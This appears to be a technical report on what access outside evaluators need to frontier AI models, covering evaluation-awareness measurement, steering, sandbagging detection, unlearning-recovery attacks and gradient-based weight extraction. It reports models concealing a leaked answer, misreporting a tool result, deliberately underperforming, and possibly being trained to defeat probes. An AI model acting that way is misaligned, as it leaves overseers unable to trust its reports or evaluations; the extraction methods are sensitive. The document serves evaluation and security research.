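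The 16% and the 6.5% are not comparable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a different model. They also sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any token's description suggested awareness. With this rule, a grader that was wrong about one description in 1,000 would flag almost 5% of transcripts by mistake. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming, both conversations about designing evaluations. Awareness was above 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations they tested, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested.

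Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method by steering the model. Steering it towards suspecting a test raised the measured rate of awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic did not raise the rate on any of 11 evaluations. The measure therefore moves in the right direction, but its absolute level means little. In a scenario that gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, the method detected less awareness than the model stated openly, because the 50 tokens it examined often did not include the short passage where the model mentioned it.

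The verbaliser also invents details. Its description of one rhyming couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. The researchers found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, especially when the same theme appeared at several neighbouring tokens. An evaluator can catch a false claim about the text by reading the text, but cannot check a claim about the model's suspicions that way.

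### Steering against the suspicion

Anthropic also steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from evaluation awareness to see whether it would behave worse. The researchers made three vectors from pairs of prompts contrasting agents that did and didn't recognise a test, outputs that were and weren't monitored, and agents that did and didn't change their behaviour when watched. They subtracted the vectors at every layer, at a tenth of the typical size of an activation, about the most they could use before the output began to break down. As a control, they steered with meaningless contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

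Steering against awareness made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to cause harm. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

The most obvious explanation is that ordinary audits made the model look somewhat safer than it was, but the vectors may also have weakened its suspicion of users. A less suspicious model would help more people with harmful plans whether or not it thought it was being tested. A control vector built from sentences about trains cannot rule this out, because those sentences have nothing to do with suspicion. A vector for distrust of the user would be a better control, so evaluators have good reason to want to choose their own contrasts.

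Apollo Research recommends that if a company steers against evaluation awareness in its own safety tests, it should give outside evaluators an equivalent tool. The company could provide a switch that applies its own steering vectors. This would let evaluators repeat Anthropic's experiment, but not test the alternative explanation. Steering also works on models that write little or no reasoning, unlike the editing of o3's written reasoning described earlier.

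### Telling mistakes from intentions

Activations can also help an evaluator judge why a model did something wrong. In one test, Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the answer without disclosing this and widened its confidence interval to look less suspicious.

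Anthropic examined this episode with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into many learned features, of which only a few are active at once. Features associated with cheating were inactive when the model wrote the search and became active after the answer appeared. Anthropic concluded that the search was probably an accident. The model's written reasoning had already revealed the cover-up, so the activations mainly helped to explain the search that came before it.

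In another case, a programming tool gave Opus 4.6 a deliberately wrong answer of 492 to a sum. The model reported the correct answer, 491, as if it had come from the tool. The verbaliser's output suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. Signs of deception appeared only when the model reported the number, which suggests that it had not planned to deceive. A separate method that traces how features influence one another supported this account.

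In these examples, someone had already noticed odd behaviour. Discovering a hidden motive from scratch is harder. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, which gave it dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. AI auditors then tried to find the motive behind these habits without seeing the training data. Anthropic reports that the auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

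That is a clear improvement, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on which layer they read. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model included the hidden motive, while those from autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through covered only individual habits. If the company lets the harness read only one layer and chooses a poor one, the evaluator could miss the most important finding.

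### Looking for hidden ability

The evidence so far is about how a model tends to behave. A capability evaluator wants to know whether the model can do more than it shows. The strongest test of that is the auditing game described earlier, in which a blue team had to find two sandbagging models among five.

Taylor and colleagues describe how the blue team made its probes. The team told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, gave it true and false statements, and trained a probe to tell the resulting activations apart. The team hoped that a direction learned from simple lies would also reveal deliberate mistakes on a test.

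This worked on Cedar, a sandbagger that underperformed on many kinds of task. Its deception scores were high on most of the evaluations, even when the researchers compared only questions it had answered correctly or only those it had got wrong. Cedar imitated a weaker model, and its transcripts showed no sign of deception. But the blue team did not trust its probes enough to act on them, and after the first phase of the game it declared Cedar the only one of the five models that anyone should deploy.

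The probes failed on Oak, which sandbagged only on computer security challenges. Their scores were no higher when Oak was underperforming than when the password unlocked its full ability. The blue team did discover that the probes were unreliable, by telling Oak to underperform and seeing that the scores did not rise as its performance fell.

One honest model triggered the probes because its decoy habit was using many double negatives. Another looked deceptive because the blue team had compared its scores with a small set of ordinary conversations. The effect disappeared when the researchers later used a larger, more varied set.

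Another approach is to add random noise to a model's weights. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, may depend on a more delicate mechanism than the ability itself, so a little noise could disrupt the sandbagging first and improve the score. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) tested this on models instructed to underperform. A single dose of noise usually improved their scores by more than any dose improved the same model when it was trying its best, in 61% of trials with the least responsive model and 100% with the most responsive. Noise also improved the scores of password-locked models.

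Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method after their game and found a much weaker effect. They divided each model's best score with noise by its score without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it performed well, whereas models instructed to underperform typically had a ratio of about 2. Taking the best of several noisy scores also raises the ratio above 1 by chance, so an evaluator could easily mistake an honest model for a sandbagger.

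The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders after the game. Features related to programming errors and hedging were active in the sandbaggers, which looked promising. But in the original, honest model, the most active feature during evaluations concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model had not refused anything. An evaluator who did not know this model was honest might have taken that feature as evidence of sandbagging.

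These methods are therefore most useful as alarms. A high probe score that passes the obvious checks is a good reason to investigate, but a low score is weak evidence about whether a model is hiding an ability, since Oak also had low scores. Even a correct alarm does not show how capable the model is, and the blue team had to train the model to find that out.

The game was also easier than a real evaluation in one respect, because the rules barred the red team from training its models to defeat probes. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such training is possible. A company that knew the evaluator's probes could cheat by training its model to defeat them, so the institute should keep the prompts that define its probes as secret as its test questions.

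### What activations reveal about the model

An interface that returns activations reveals the model's hidden width, which is the length of each activation vector. If the harness can request any layer by number, it can count the layers by requesting higher numbers until the interface returns an error. Many large models divide their layers into smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, has proposed an interface that lets evaluators analyse this routing. Routing data can reveal how many experts the model has and how many each token uses, which would help a competitor estimate the cost of running the model.

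The final hidden state is especially sensitive because the model multiplies it by W to get the logits. The toy model's hidden state is (2, 1) for one prompt and (1, 3) for another, and the logits for token C are 0 and −2.5. If C's row in W is (a, b), then

2a + b = 0

a + 3b = −2.5

so a is 0.5 and b is −1. Two prompts are enough because the toy model has a width of two. The same calculation for a larger model is a linear regression, and it needs as many independent pairs of hidden states and logits as the model is wide. For the illustrative model that means 8,192 pairs, far fewer than the institute's evaluation would supply. Logits alone reveal W only up to an unknown multiplication, whereas this method gives the exact matrix apart from rounding errors.

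Steering can reveal W too. If the harness adds (−1, −1) to the toy model's hidden state of (2, 1), the state becomes (1, 0) and the logits become 1, 0, 0.5 and −1, which are the entries in the first column of W. Limiting the strength of the steering would not prevent this, because the toy model's logits change in proportion to the addition, even when it is small. The company should therefore not let the harness read or steer the final hidden state if the harness also returns logits.

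Earlier layers are harder to copy. Each combines several matrix multiplications with nonlinear steps, so a regression on the layer's input and output will not recover its weights. An attacker could instead train a copy of a single layer to reproduce its outputs from the same inputs, which is easier than copying the whole model at once. Each of the illustrative model's 80 layers has about 850 million weights, and each token gives the attacker 8,192 output numbers. About 104,000 tokens would therefore provide as many numbers as the layer has weights, and the institute's evaluation is nearly that long. The copy might still be inaccurate, but the company cannot assume that an ordinary-sized evaluation is too small to help an attacker.

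Reading values from inside a layer would be much more dangerous. Nearly all of a layer's weights are in matrices, and anyone who can see enough varied input vectors to a matrix, along with the matching outputs, can solve for the matrix, just as with W. An interface that returned every intermediate value would let the harness recover whole layers this way. Returning activations only at a few widely spaced boundaries between layers is much safer.

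### Keeping the vectors in the model compartment

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface that returns the results of an analysis without revealing the model's weights. A probe that runs in the model compartment fits this idea, but it can reveal full activations if the harness can choose any direction. For a three-number activation, the harness can send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and read all three numbers from the scores. The harness also needs the hidden width to write a direction of the right length.

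The company can avoid both problems by having the model compartment compute the direction itself. The harness sends pairs of prompts, as in the evaluation-awareness example, and the compartment takes the difference between their average activations. It keeps the direction and returns only scores. The institute can define steering vectors the same way without seeing them, including the controls for an experiment like Anthropic's.

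The interface would still need to limit the number of directions, because a harness with thousands could reconstruct most of each activation. With a limit of 100, the harness would receive at most 100 numbers about each 8,192-number activation, however many tokens it tested. Over the institute's evaluation, scores for 100 directions at every token would total 10 million numbers, compared with 819 million for one layer's raw activations.

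The interface should give the harness a probe score for each token. Taylor and colleagues concluded that looking more closely at which tokens triggered a probe could have given the blue team more confidence in it. An average score for a whole answer would hide that only the double negatives had triggered the probe. The harness should also be able to repeat the check that exposed Oak's faulty probe, which needs only prompts and scores.

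The institute could not build a natural language autoencoder from activations alone, because both halves start as copies of the model they describe. The company would have to train one and run it in the model compartment. The harness would then receive a description of fewer than 500 tokens, or at most about 8,500 bits, in place of an activation of about 131,000 bits. The disadvantage is that the company would supply the tool used to evaluate its own model. The institute could test the tool on prompts that varied in how obviously they were evaluations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did.

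It would also be slow. If the institute wants 50 descriptions for each of its 500 answers, and each description takes 300 tokens, the verbaliser would have to write 7.5 million tokens, 75 times as many as the answers contain.

### The cost of reading activations in an enclave

Pour Demain has used vLLM-Lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute, to test activation capture in an enclave. The test ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 processors. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the enclave increased the running time by 33% to 38%. Both work for Tinfoil, which provided the enclave.

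Most of the extra time came from turning off CUDA Graphs, a technique vLLM uses to run models faster. A graphics processor (GPU) normally receives its instructions from the computer's main processor, and a single token can take hundreds of them. With CUDA Graphs, vLLM records the whole sequence once and replays it for each token. vLLM-Lens has to turn this off because it copies activations using ordinary code that runs between layers, and the replay skips that code. An enclave encrypts the traffic between the two processors, so sending hundreds of separate instructions takes much longer than sending a single instruction to replay the recording.

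McCann-Sayles and Verma separated the two effects:

| Configuration | Time without enclave | Time with enclave | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA Graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| vLLM without CUDA Graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The times appear to come from a different model, because the table lists GLM-5.1's overheads separately (6.7% with CUDA Graphs and 33.4% with vLLM-Lens). The 33% to 38% range therefore seems to combine results from two models.

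These percentages also leave out the largest slowdown. Turning off CUDA Graphs made the model about 3.6 times slower even without an enclave. vLLM-Lens inside an enclave took 4.9 times as long as ordinary vLLM outside one.

Little independent data is available to check these figures. In a later post, Tinfoil (2026) says it found only one public study of enclaves with several processors of this generation, and that study used emulated drivers. The explanation is still plausible, because Phala, which also works on confidential computing, describes a scheduling method in vLLM that saves about 3 milliseconds per step outside an enclave but adds about 4 milliseconds per step inside one.

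Better software could recover much of the lost time. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the recording only for the layers the evaluator wants to read. The institute could also generate all its answers at full speed, then pass each finished answer through the model again to collect the activations. The model can process a finished answer in a single pass, as in a scoring call, so a 200-token answer would need one slow step instead of 200. Rounding might make the activations differ slightly from the originals. Reading one layer instead of all 80 would also reduce the data for the institute's 100,000 tokens from about 131 gigabytes to 1.6.

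The second pass helps less with steering, which has to happen while the model is generating text. The institute could save time by steering only on questions where a probe result or transcript already warranted a closer look.

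## Gradients

Anthropic's researchers built their steering vectors by comparing pairs of prompts, then ran the model to see what each vector did. An evaluator with gradient access can instead calculate which small change would raise a chosen score fastest. But gradients depend closely on the model's weights, so they can also help an attacker copy the model.

### Inputs, activations and weights

An input gradient measures how a score changes with the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. Tlaie and Farrell suggest using gradients for attribution, which means finding the parts of an input that most influenced the output, and for detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave unexpectedly. If the model refuses one of the institute's questions, attribution might identify the word "exploit" as an important influence. A gradient describes only the effect of very small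 changes to the vectors, so the institute should then check the result by deleting the word and asking again, which requires only text access.

Input gradients can also guide a search for prompts that bring out a behaviour. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so nobody can try them all. A method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) starts with one prompt and improves it by swapping tokens. Suppose the vector for one token is (1, 0), and the gradient of the score with respect to that vector is (0.5, −2). Swapping in a token with the vector (0, −1) changes the vector by (−1, −1), so the predicted change in the score is

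0.5 × (−1) + (−2) × (−1) = 1.5

One gradient calculation predicts the effect of swapping any token in the vocabulary into any of the 20 positions, a total of two million possible swaps. The predictions are rough because a swap is a large change, so GCG runs the model on a few hundred promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

An activation gradient shows how to change the model's internal state to make an output more likely. The toy model gives B a probability of 0.24, and the gradient of B's log-probability with respect to the hidden state is about (−0.66, 0.82). Moving the hidden state a distance of 1 in that direction changes it from (2, 1) to about (1.37, 1.78) and raises B's probability to 0.51. Evaluators limit the distance because a large enough change could produce almost any output.

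A weight gradient shows how to change the model itself. Fine-tuning calculates this gradient on a few examples, moves each weight slightly and repeats.

### Recovering knowledge that prompts miss

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of these methods. The researchers used eight "unlearning" methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that another team had published, for a total of 65 models.

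They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and two of those, GCG and AutoPrompt, used gradients to choose the tokens. The other six tampered with the model. One perturbed the vectors for the prompt's tokens, one perturbed the activations at layer 5, one removed 15% of the weights, and three fine-tuned the model. The table shows scores on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test, for the best version from each unlearning method. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would score about 25%.

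| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Random misdirection with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
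| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who could change only the prompt would have concluded that most of these models knew little about hazardous biology. Tampering showed that seven of the eight still had most of the knowledge. The exception was the model trained with tamper attack resistance, a method that also damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently.

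On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Some of the training used biology papers, which might have taught the models something new. But for six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples of harmless biology raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. A model can learn very little from one such step, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

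The results are much less favourable to gradient-guided prompt search. The prompt attacks included GCG and AutoPrompt, but for five of the eight methods, the best prompt attack raised the score by only one or two points. The researchers usually averaged over several runs of each gradient-guided attack, so the best single run may have done better. Charnock and colleagues cite the study to support white-box access, but its strongest results come from fine-tuning, which they class as grey-box when the evaluator supplies only the training data.

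Across the 65 models, the success of activation perturbations correlated with the success of prompt attacks, so perturbing activations may help to predict which models are vulnerable to prompts that nobody has tried. The improvement in prediction seems modest. Che and colleagues used sets of four attacks to predict the worst result from any prompt attack, and the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the set included tampering attacks.

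A harder test compared fine-tuning with a secret prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat the attack on 60 of the 65 models, but the attack did better on the other five. An evaluator therefore can't treat the score after fine-tuning as a guaranteed upper limit on what prompts could achieve.

### Finding an ability or forcing an answer

In the toy example above, the gradient made the model favour B, but the correct answer was A. The same calculation can push a model towards any answer the evaluator names, so a higher score on the questions used in the search proves very little. A perturbation of 8,192 numbers can hold about 131,000 bits, far more than the 1,000 bits needed for the answer key to 500 four-choice questions.

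Che and colleagues guarded against this by designing each attack to work on any question. The institute could search for attacks with 100 of its questions and count only the results on the other 400. Even then, a higher score may partly reflect better test-taking in general. The best prompt attack raised the original Llama model's score from 70% to 75%, although nobody had removed any of that model's knowledge.

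The benefit is also unproven for tasks with many steps. A gradient needs a score that changes smoothly, such as the log-probability of a fixed answer. The result of a 50-command attempt to break into a server doesn't change smoothly, because the model samples text at every step and the attempt either succeeds or fails. The evaluator could instead use the log-probability of a series of commands known to work, but would need to have such a series already, and the model might succeed by another route.

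All 65 models also came from one small model, and researchers had suppressed a single kind of knowledge. A frontier model that deliberately underperforms may respond differently. Che and colleagues found that success on WMDP-Bio poorly predicted results on a separate biology test from the UK AI Security Institute, after accounting for the correlation between the two tests.

### How gradients reveal weights

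The simplest leak occurs in a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. Take a network with two such units:

f(x) = 2·max(0, x₁) + 3·max(0, x₂)

At the input (1, 1), both units are active and the gradient is (2, 3). At (−1, 1), the first unit is off and the gradient is (0, 3). Subtracting the second gradient from the first gives (2, 0), which is the first unit's contribution.

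An attacker who knows none of the weights can find where a unit switches on by testing the gradient halfway between two inputs with different gradients. The gradient must still change within one half of the line, so the attacker repeats the test on that half. After 20 rounds, the two inputs are about two millionths apart. In a larger network, only one unit is likely to switch in such a small gap, so the difference between the gradients gives the weights of that unit alone.

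The attacker can't tell from the difference which side of the gap the unit is active on, because replacing 2·max(0, x₁) with 2·max(0, −x₁) would give the same (2, 0). The attacker can find out by comparing a few of the network's outputs.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proved that this method recovers a two-layer ReLU network under certain assumptions about its weights. The number of requests grows roughly in proportion to h log h, where h is the number of hidden units, and does not depend on the number of inputs, d. Without gradients, an attacker needs at least on the order of d × h requests. Gradients reduce the number of requests because each gradient contains d numbers, so a company that sets a budget should count the numbers it returns as well as the requests.

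The researchers also trained copies of image classifiers to match the originals' gradients. A copy of a small network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient requests, compared with 1,000 requests for ordinary predictions. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of requests only about tenfold. Averaging each gradient over slightly altered versions of the image gave almost no protection against copying.

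### Why large language models have been harder to copy

Carlini and colleagues list several reasons why attacks of this kind had not scaled to production language models by 2024. Some of these reasons are weaker when an evaluator has deep access.

**Discrete inputs.** The search above needs inputs halfway between two others, but no token is halfway between "cat" and "dog". An interface that let the harness submit vectors in place of tokens would remove this obstacle, and steering comes close to allowing that.

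**Smooth activation functions.** Many language models use activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, which curve gradually and have no sharp switching point. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) measured this curvature instead of looking for switching points. They attacked the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token's vector separately, in small image models. With 8,193 requests, they recovered the directions of its first set of weights with an average similarity above 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. When they replaced the feed-forward part with a copy built from those directions, the model's top answer stayed the same more than 92% of the time.

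An attacker must send chosen vectors into that part of the layer and read the raw output, which ordinary users cannot do. The number of requests also grows with the square of the width, so one set of measurements would take about 134 million requests at the illustrative model's width of 8,192. Access to gradients would mean far fewer requests, because the bending is the rate at which the gradient changes. An attacker could measure the bending for one chosen combination of outputs with about 16,000 gradient requests.

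**Attention and normalisation.** Attention lets each token's vector depend on all the earlier tokens, so an attacker sees many effects mixed together. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows how to separate these effects in a single attention layer and extends the method to a one-layer transformer. The proof assumes that the attacker sees exact outputs and can freely choose the input vectors. For a layer of width 8,192 with 64 attention heads, the method would take about 17 billion requests. Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size, which hides its original length from anyone who sees only what comes after.

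Production models are orders of magnitude larger than any model such attacks have recovered. Recent work still focuses on simple targets. For example, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) attacks fully connected ReLU networks whose architecture the attacker already knows.

**Limited precision.** Rounding is weak protection, as it was for log-probabilities. It can erase the small differences the attacker needs, but when Hasan and Vassilev rounded the outputs or added noise, comparing inputs that were further apart restored an average similarity of about 0.91.

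These obstacles matter less to an attacker who wants only an approximate copy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, describes MEGEX, a method that uses gradients to train a copy without any of the original training data.

### What a weight gradient contains

A linear layer multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights W to produce an output vector y. If the weight in row i and column j rises by a small amount, output yᵢ rises by that amount times xⱼ. Let δᵢ be the rate at which the score changes with yᵢ. The list of these rates is the error signal, and the gradient for the weight is

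δᵢ × xⱼ

The whole weight gradient is therefore a multiplication table of the error signal and the input. In the toy model's last layer, the input is the hidden state (2, 1). If the score is the log-probability of A, the error signal is 1 minus A's probability for A, and minus the token's own probability for each of the others:

| Token | Error signal | Gradient for its row of W |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | (0.71, 0.36) |
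| B | −0.24 | (−0.47, −0.24) |
| C | −0.09 | (−0.17, −0.09) |
| D | −0.03 | (−0.06, −0.03) |

Apart from rounding, every row is a multiple of (2, 1), so the gradient reveals the hidden state except for its scale. If the harness also receives A's log-probability, −0.44, it can calculate that the first error is 0.36, which fixes the scale. A single request then reveals the exact hidden state and the probability of every token. With enough such requests, the harness could calculate W, except for a vector added to every row, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

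The same rule applies to every matrix in the model. Weight gradients therefore reveal the inputs to matrices deep inside each layer, and the company has good reason to hide those inputs. For a longer text, the gradient is a sum over many tokens, so the separate inputs are harder to extract, but a harness could request the gradient for one token at a time. A full weight gradient for the illustrative model would also contain 70 billion numbers, one for each weight.

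Weight gradients can expose the evaluator's secrets too. A language model looks up a vector for each input token in a table. If the model uses this table only for its inputs, the table's gradient is zero for every token that does not appear in the text, because those tokens' vectors don't affect the output. Anyone who saw the gradient could therefore list the words in the institute's question, though not their order. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) includes training data among the things attackers try to reconstruct from gradients. If the model compartment calculates weight gradients, the institute should check that the compartment's code deletes them, along with any fine-tuned weights, before the company can read them.

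### Running the search in the model compartment

The company could instead install an optimiser, such as GCG, in the model compartment. The harness would send a starting prompt and a target behaviour, and the optimiser would search for prompts that produce that behaviour and return only the best ones. This resembles what Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run processes on a model without being able to copy it.

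A prompt of 20 tokens can carry at most about 332 bits, compared with 2.6 million for the gradients of its token vectors. The compartment should also keep GCG's predictions for the two million possible swaps inside. Each position has a list of 100,000 predictions, all calculated from a gradient of only 8,192 numbers, so these lists can reveal the model's width in the same way as full logits. About 410 gradient calculations would provide enough lists to do this. Each GCG attack by Che and colleagues used 10 to 50 calculations, so an attacker could collect the lists from 9 to 41 ordinary searches.

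The optimiser needs to be a fixed program that both sides can read, because secret code from the institute could encode the model's width in its choice of tokens. GCG is a public method, so neither side has much reason to keep the program secret, and attestation can show that the agreed version ran.

The institute needs little trust to accept a successful search, because the harness can send the resulting prompt through the ordinary interface and check whether the behaviour appears. A failed search is much harder to interpret, because the optimiser may have stopped too early, contained a bug or not returned its best result. The institute would also have to trust the company's code for calculating gradients, which an ordinary serving system does not need. An upper-bound claim relies on failed searches, so it depends heavily on trust in both the optimiser and the gradient code.

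The institute can test some of the optimiser's work. It could run the same optimiser on an open model and compare the results with those from its own copy. It could also rescore the returned prompts through ordinary scoring calls, and a mismatch with the optimiser's scores would suggest that the optimiser had used a different model. Finally, it could have the compartment train copies of the model that show an ability only after a secret phrase. If the optimiser brought out the ability in 18 of 20 such copies, the institute would have some idea of how often the optimiser fails, though a natural weakness might be harder to find than a planted one.

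The compartment could handle internal perturbations in the same way. It would find the vector, keep it and apply it when the harness sends further questions, so the harness would see only the resulting text. The program should enforce an agreed limit on the size of the perturbation, and the harness should measure the result on questions that the search did not use.

The prompts may be dangerous, because a prompt that unlocks a harmful ability could also work on the public product. Until the company fixes the weakness, the release channel should probably report only how many searches succeeded.

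The institute also has options that don't require gradients from the company's model. Two of the prompt attacks in the study by Che and colleagues used no gradients and needed only 630 and 1,920 passes through the model, well within a budget of 100,000 scoring calls. The institute could also search for prompts on an open model, where it can calculate gradients freely, and try them on the company's model. If the company adds gradient code to the model compartment, fine-tuning is probably the best first use of that code, because fine-tuning recovered far more hidden knowledge than prompt search did.

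## Which access different evaluation claims require

Fine-tuning exposed more hidden knowledge than any search for prompts, even though an evaluator who fine-tunes a model may receive only text from it. The widest interface is therefore not always the most useful. The institute should decide what claim it wants to make, then request the narrowest interface that can support it.

| Claim | Narrowest interface that can support it | What may help more than a wider interface |
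|---|---|---|
| The model can do at least this | Sampled text | Information about the training data |
| The new model is better than the old one | Sampled text from both models under the same settings | Continued access to the old model |
| The model does this at a certain, very low rate | Scoring calls and sampled text | Information about customers' requests |
| The model cannot do this, and nobody suspects sandbagging | Sampled text, sampling controls and a helpful-only variant | Fine-tuning |
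| The model cannot do this, and it may be sandbagging | The same, with the raw chain of thought, probe scores and steering | Fine-tuning, earlier versions of the model and information about its training |

### Claims that text can support

Suppose the institute reports that the model solved 300 of its 500 questions. A critic could object that the model had memorised the answers or that the grader was too generous. Information about the training data would help rule out memorisation, and transcripts would show whether the grader was right. Activations and gradients would do little to settle either objection.

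A comparison needs more care with the statistics than with the interface. Say the old model solves 300 questions and the new one solves 320, a gain of four percentage points. If the institute treats the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the gain is about 3.1 points, so the difference could easily be chance. But both models answered the same questions. If the new model solved 40 questions that the old one failed, and failed 20 that the old one solved, the standard error is

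√(60 − 20² / 500) / 500 ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5 points, and the gain is much harder to dismiss. The harness needs only text for this calculation. However, the release channel has to carry the counts of 40 and 20, because the two total scores do not reveal how often the models disagreed.

The company also has to keep the old model running under the same settings. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders need this stable access to repeat an evaluation, and that it stops a company from publishing only its best runs.

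To measure the rate of a rare behaviour, the harness needs scoring calls, plus samples if the behaviour can take many forms. Even an exact measurement applies only to the prompts the institute tried. A model might give a harmful answer to one in 10,000 of those prompts and to one in a million of its customers' requests, or the reverse. Information about what customers ask would help the institute estimate the rate for their requests, but even the widest query interface doesn't provide it.

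### Claims about what a model cannot do

An upper-bound claim should specify who might try to use the ability. "No customer can get the model to do this in 100 attempts" is a claim about people who have only the public product. An evaluator can test it with text access alone, if the evaluator is at least as skilled and persistent as the customers. "The model cannot do this" also covers a thief who steals the weights and fine-tunes the model, so an evaluator who has not tried fine-tuning has little basis for claiming it.

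Fine-tuning is therefore the most useful addition even when nobody suspects sandbagging. If the company refuses, the institute can still publish the narrower claim, but it should state that it assumed the model was cooperating, since sandbagging may have occurred without anyone suspecting it.

When sandbagging is a serious possibility, evaluators should again try fine-tuning first, because it worked on every sandbagger in the auditing game. The raw chain of thought, probe scores and steering can help reveal sandbagging, but they cannot replace a proper attempt to elicit the ability.

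Earlier versions of the model, called checkpoints, could help without widening the interface. Suppose a checkpoint from late in training solves 200 of the institute's questions and the finished model solves only 120. If the score dropped because safety training taught the model to refuse, a helpful-only variant should recover most of the loss. If the variant doesn't, the institute has good reason to suspect sandbagging. A model that had underperformed from early in training would show no drop, so a steady record is weaker evidence that a model isn't sandbagging.

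The institute can use information about training to estimate what score to expect, then compare that with the actual score. A low score in virology is unsurprising if the company removed virology papers from the training data, but suspicious if it trained the model on thousands of them. The institute should also ask whether the company penalised the model for mentioning tests in its chain of thought. If it did, the absence of such remarks is much weaker evidence that the model had not detected the test.

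### How much access evaluators want

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. The paper argues that a model has far too many possible inputs to test, so evaluators who see only outputs must guess which inputs to try and can easily miss jailbreaks and backdoors. These evaluators also cannot study a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A company that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

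These arguments mainly concern upper bounds and explanations of behaviour. They do not undermine a lower-bound claim, which needs only successful examples. An enclave also weakens the argument about companies that know the tests, because it hides the questions from them. A switch that turns filters off partly addresses the argument about studying filters separately, and the harness still receives only text.

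Casper and colleagues also list the evaluation techniques that each kind of access permits. "De facto white-box" access permits every technique that full white-box access does, including gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning, but does not let anyone copy the weights. An enclave could therefore provide the much deeper access the paper asks for without ever releasing the weights. However, a harness that could run any process would need a far wider interface than any claim in the table requires.

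Charnock and colleagues turn the general argument into three access levels, which include information and time as well as access to the model:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text, raw chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only variants and a switch for the safety filters | System prompt, topics excluded from training and details of the safeguards | At least 20 working days |
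| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1, plus sampling settings, tool configurations and the methods of internal evaluations | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | AL2, plus full access to activations, gradients, logits and filters, and fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines | AL2, plus a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 working days |

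They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the evaluation or when privacy tools can make deep access safe. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies.

AL2 would support the first four claims in the table of claims and provide the fine-tuning needed for the fifth. The fifth also needs probes and steering, which are part of AL3. AL3 grants full access to activations, gradients and logits, but the institute could manage with probe scores and steering vectors that stay in the model compartment. An enclave could therefore support the fifth claim, the most demanding one, while revealing much less than AL3 would.

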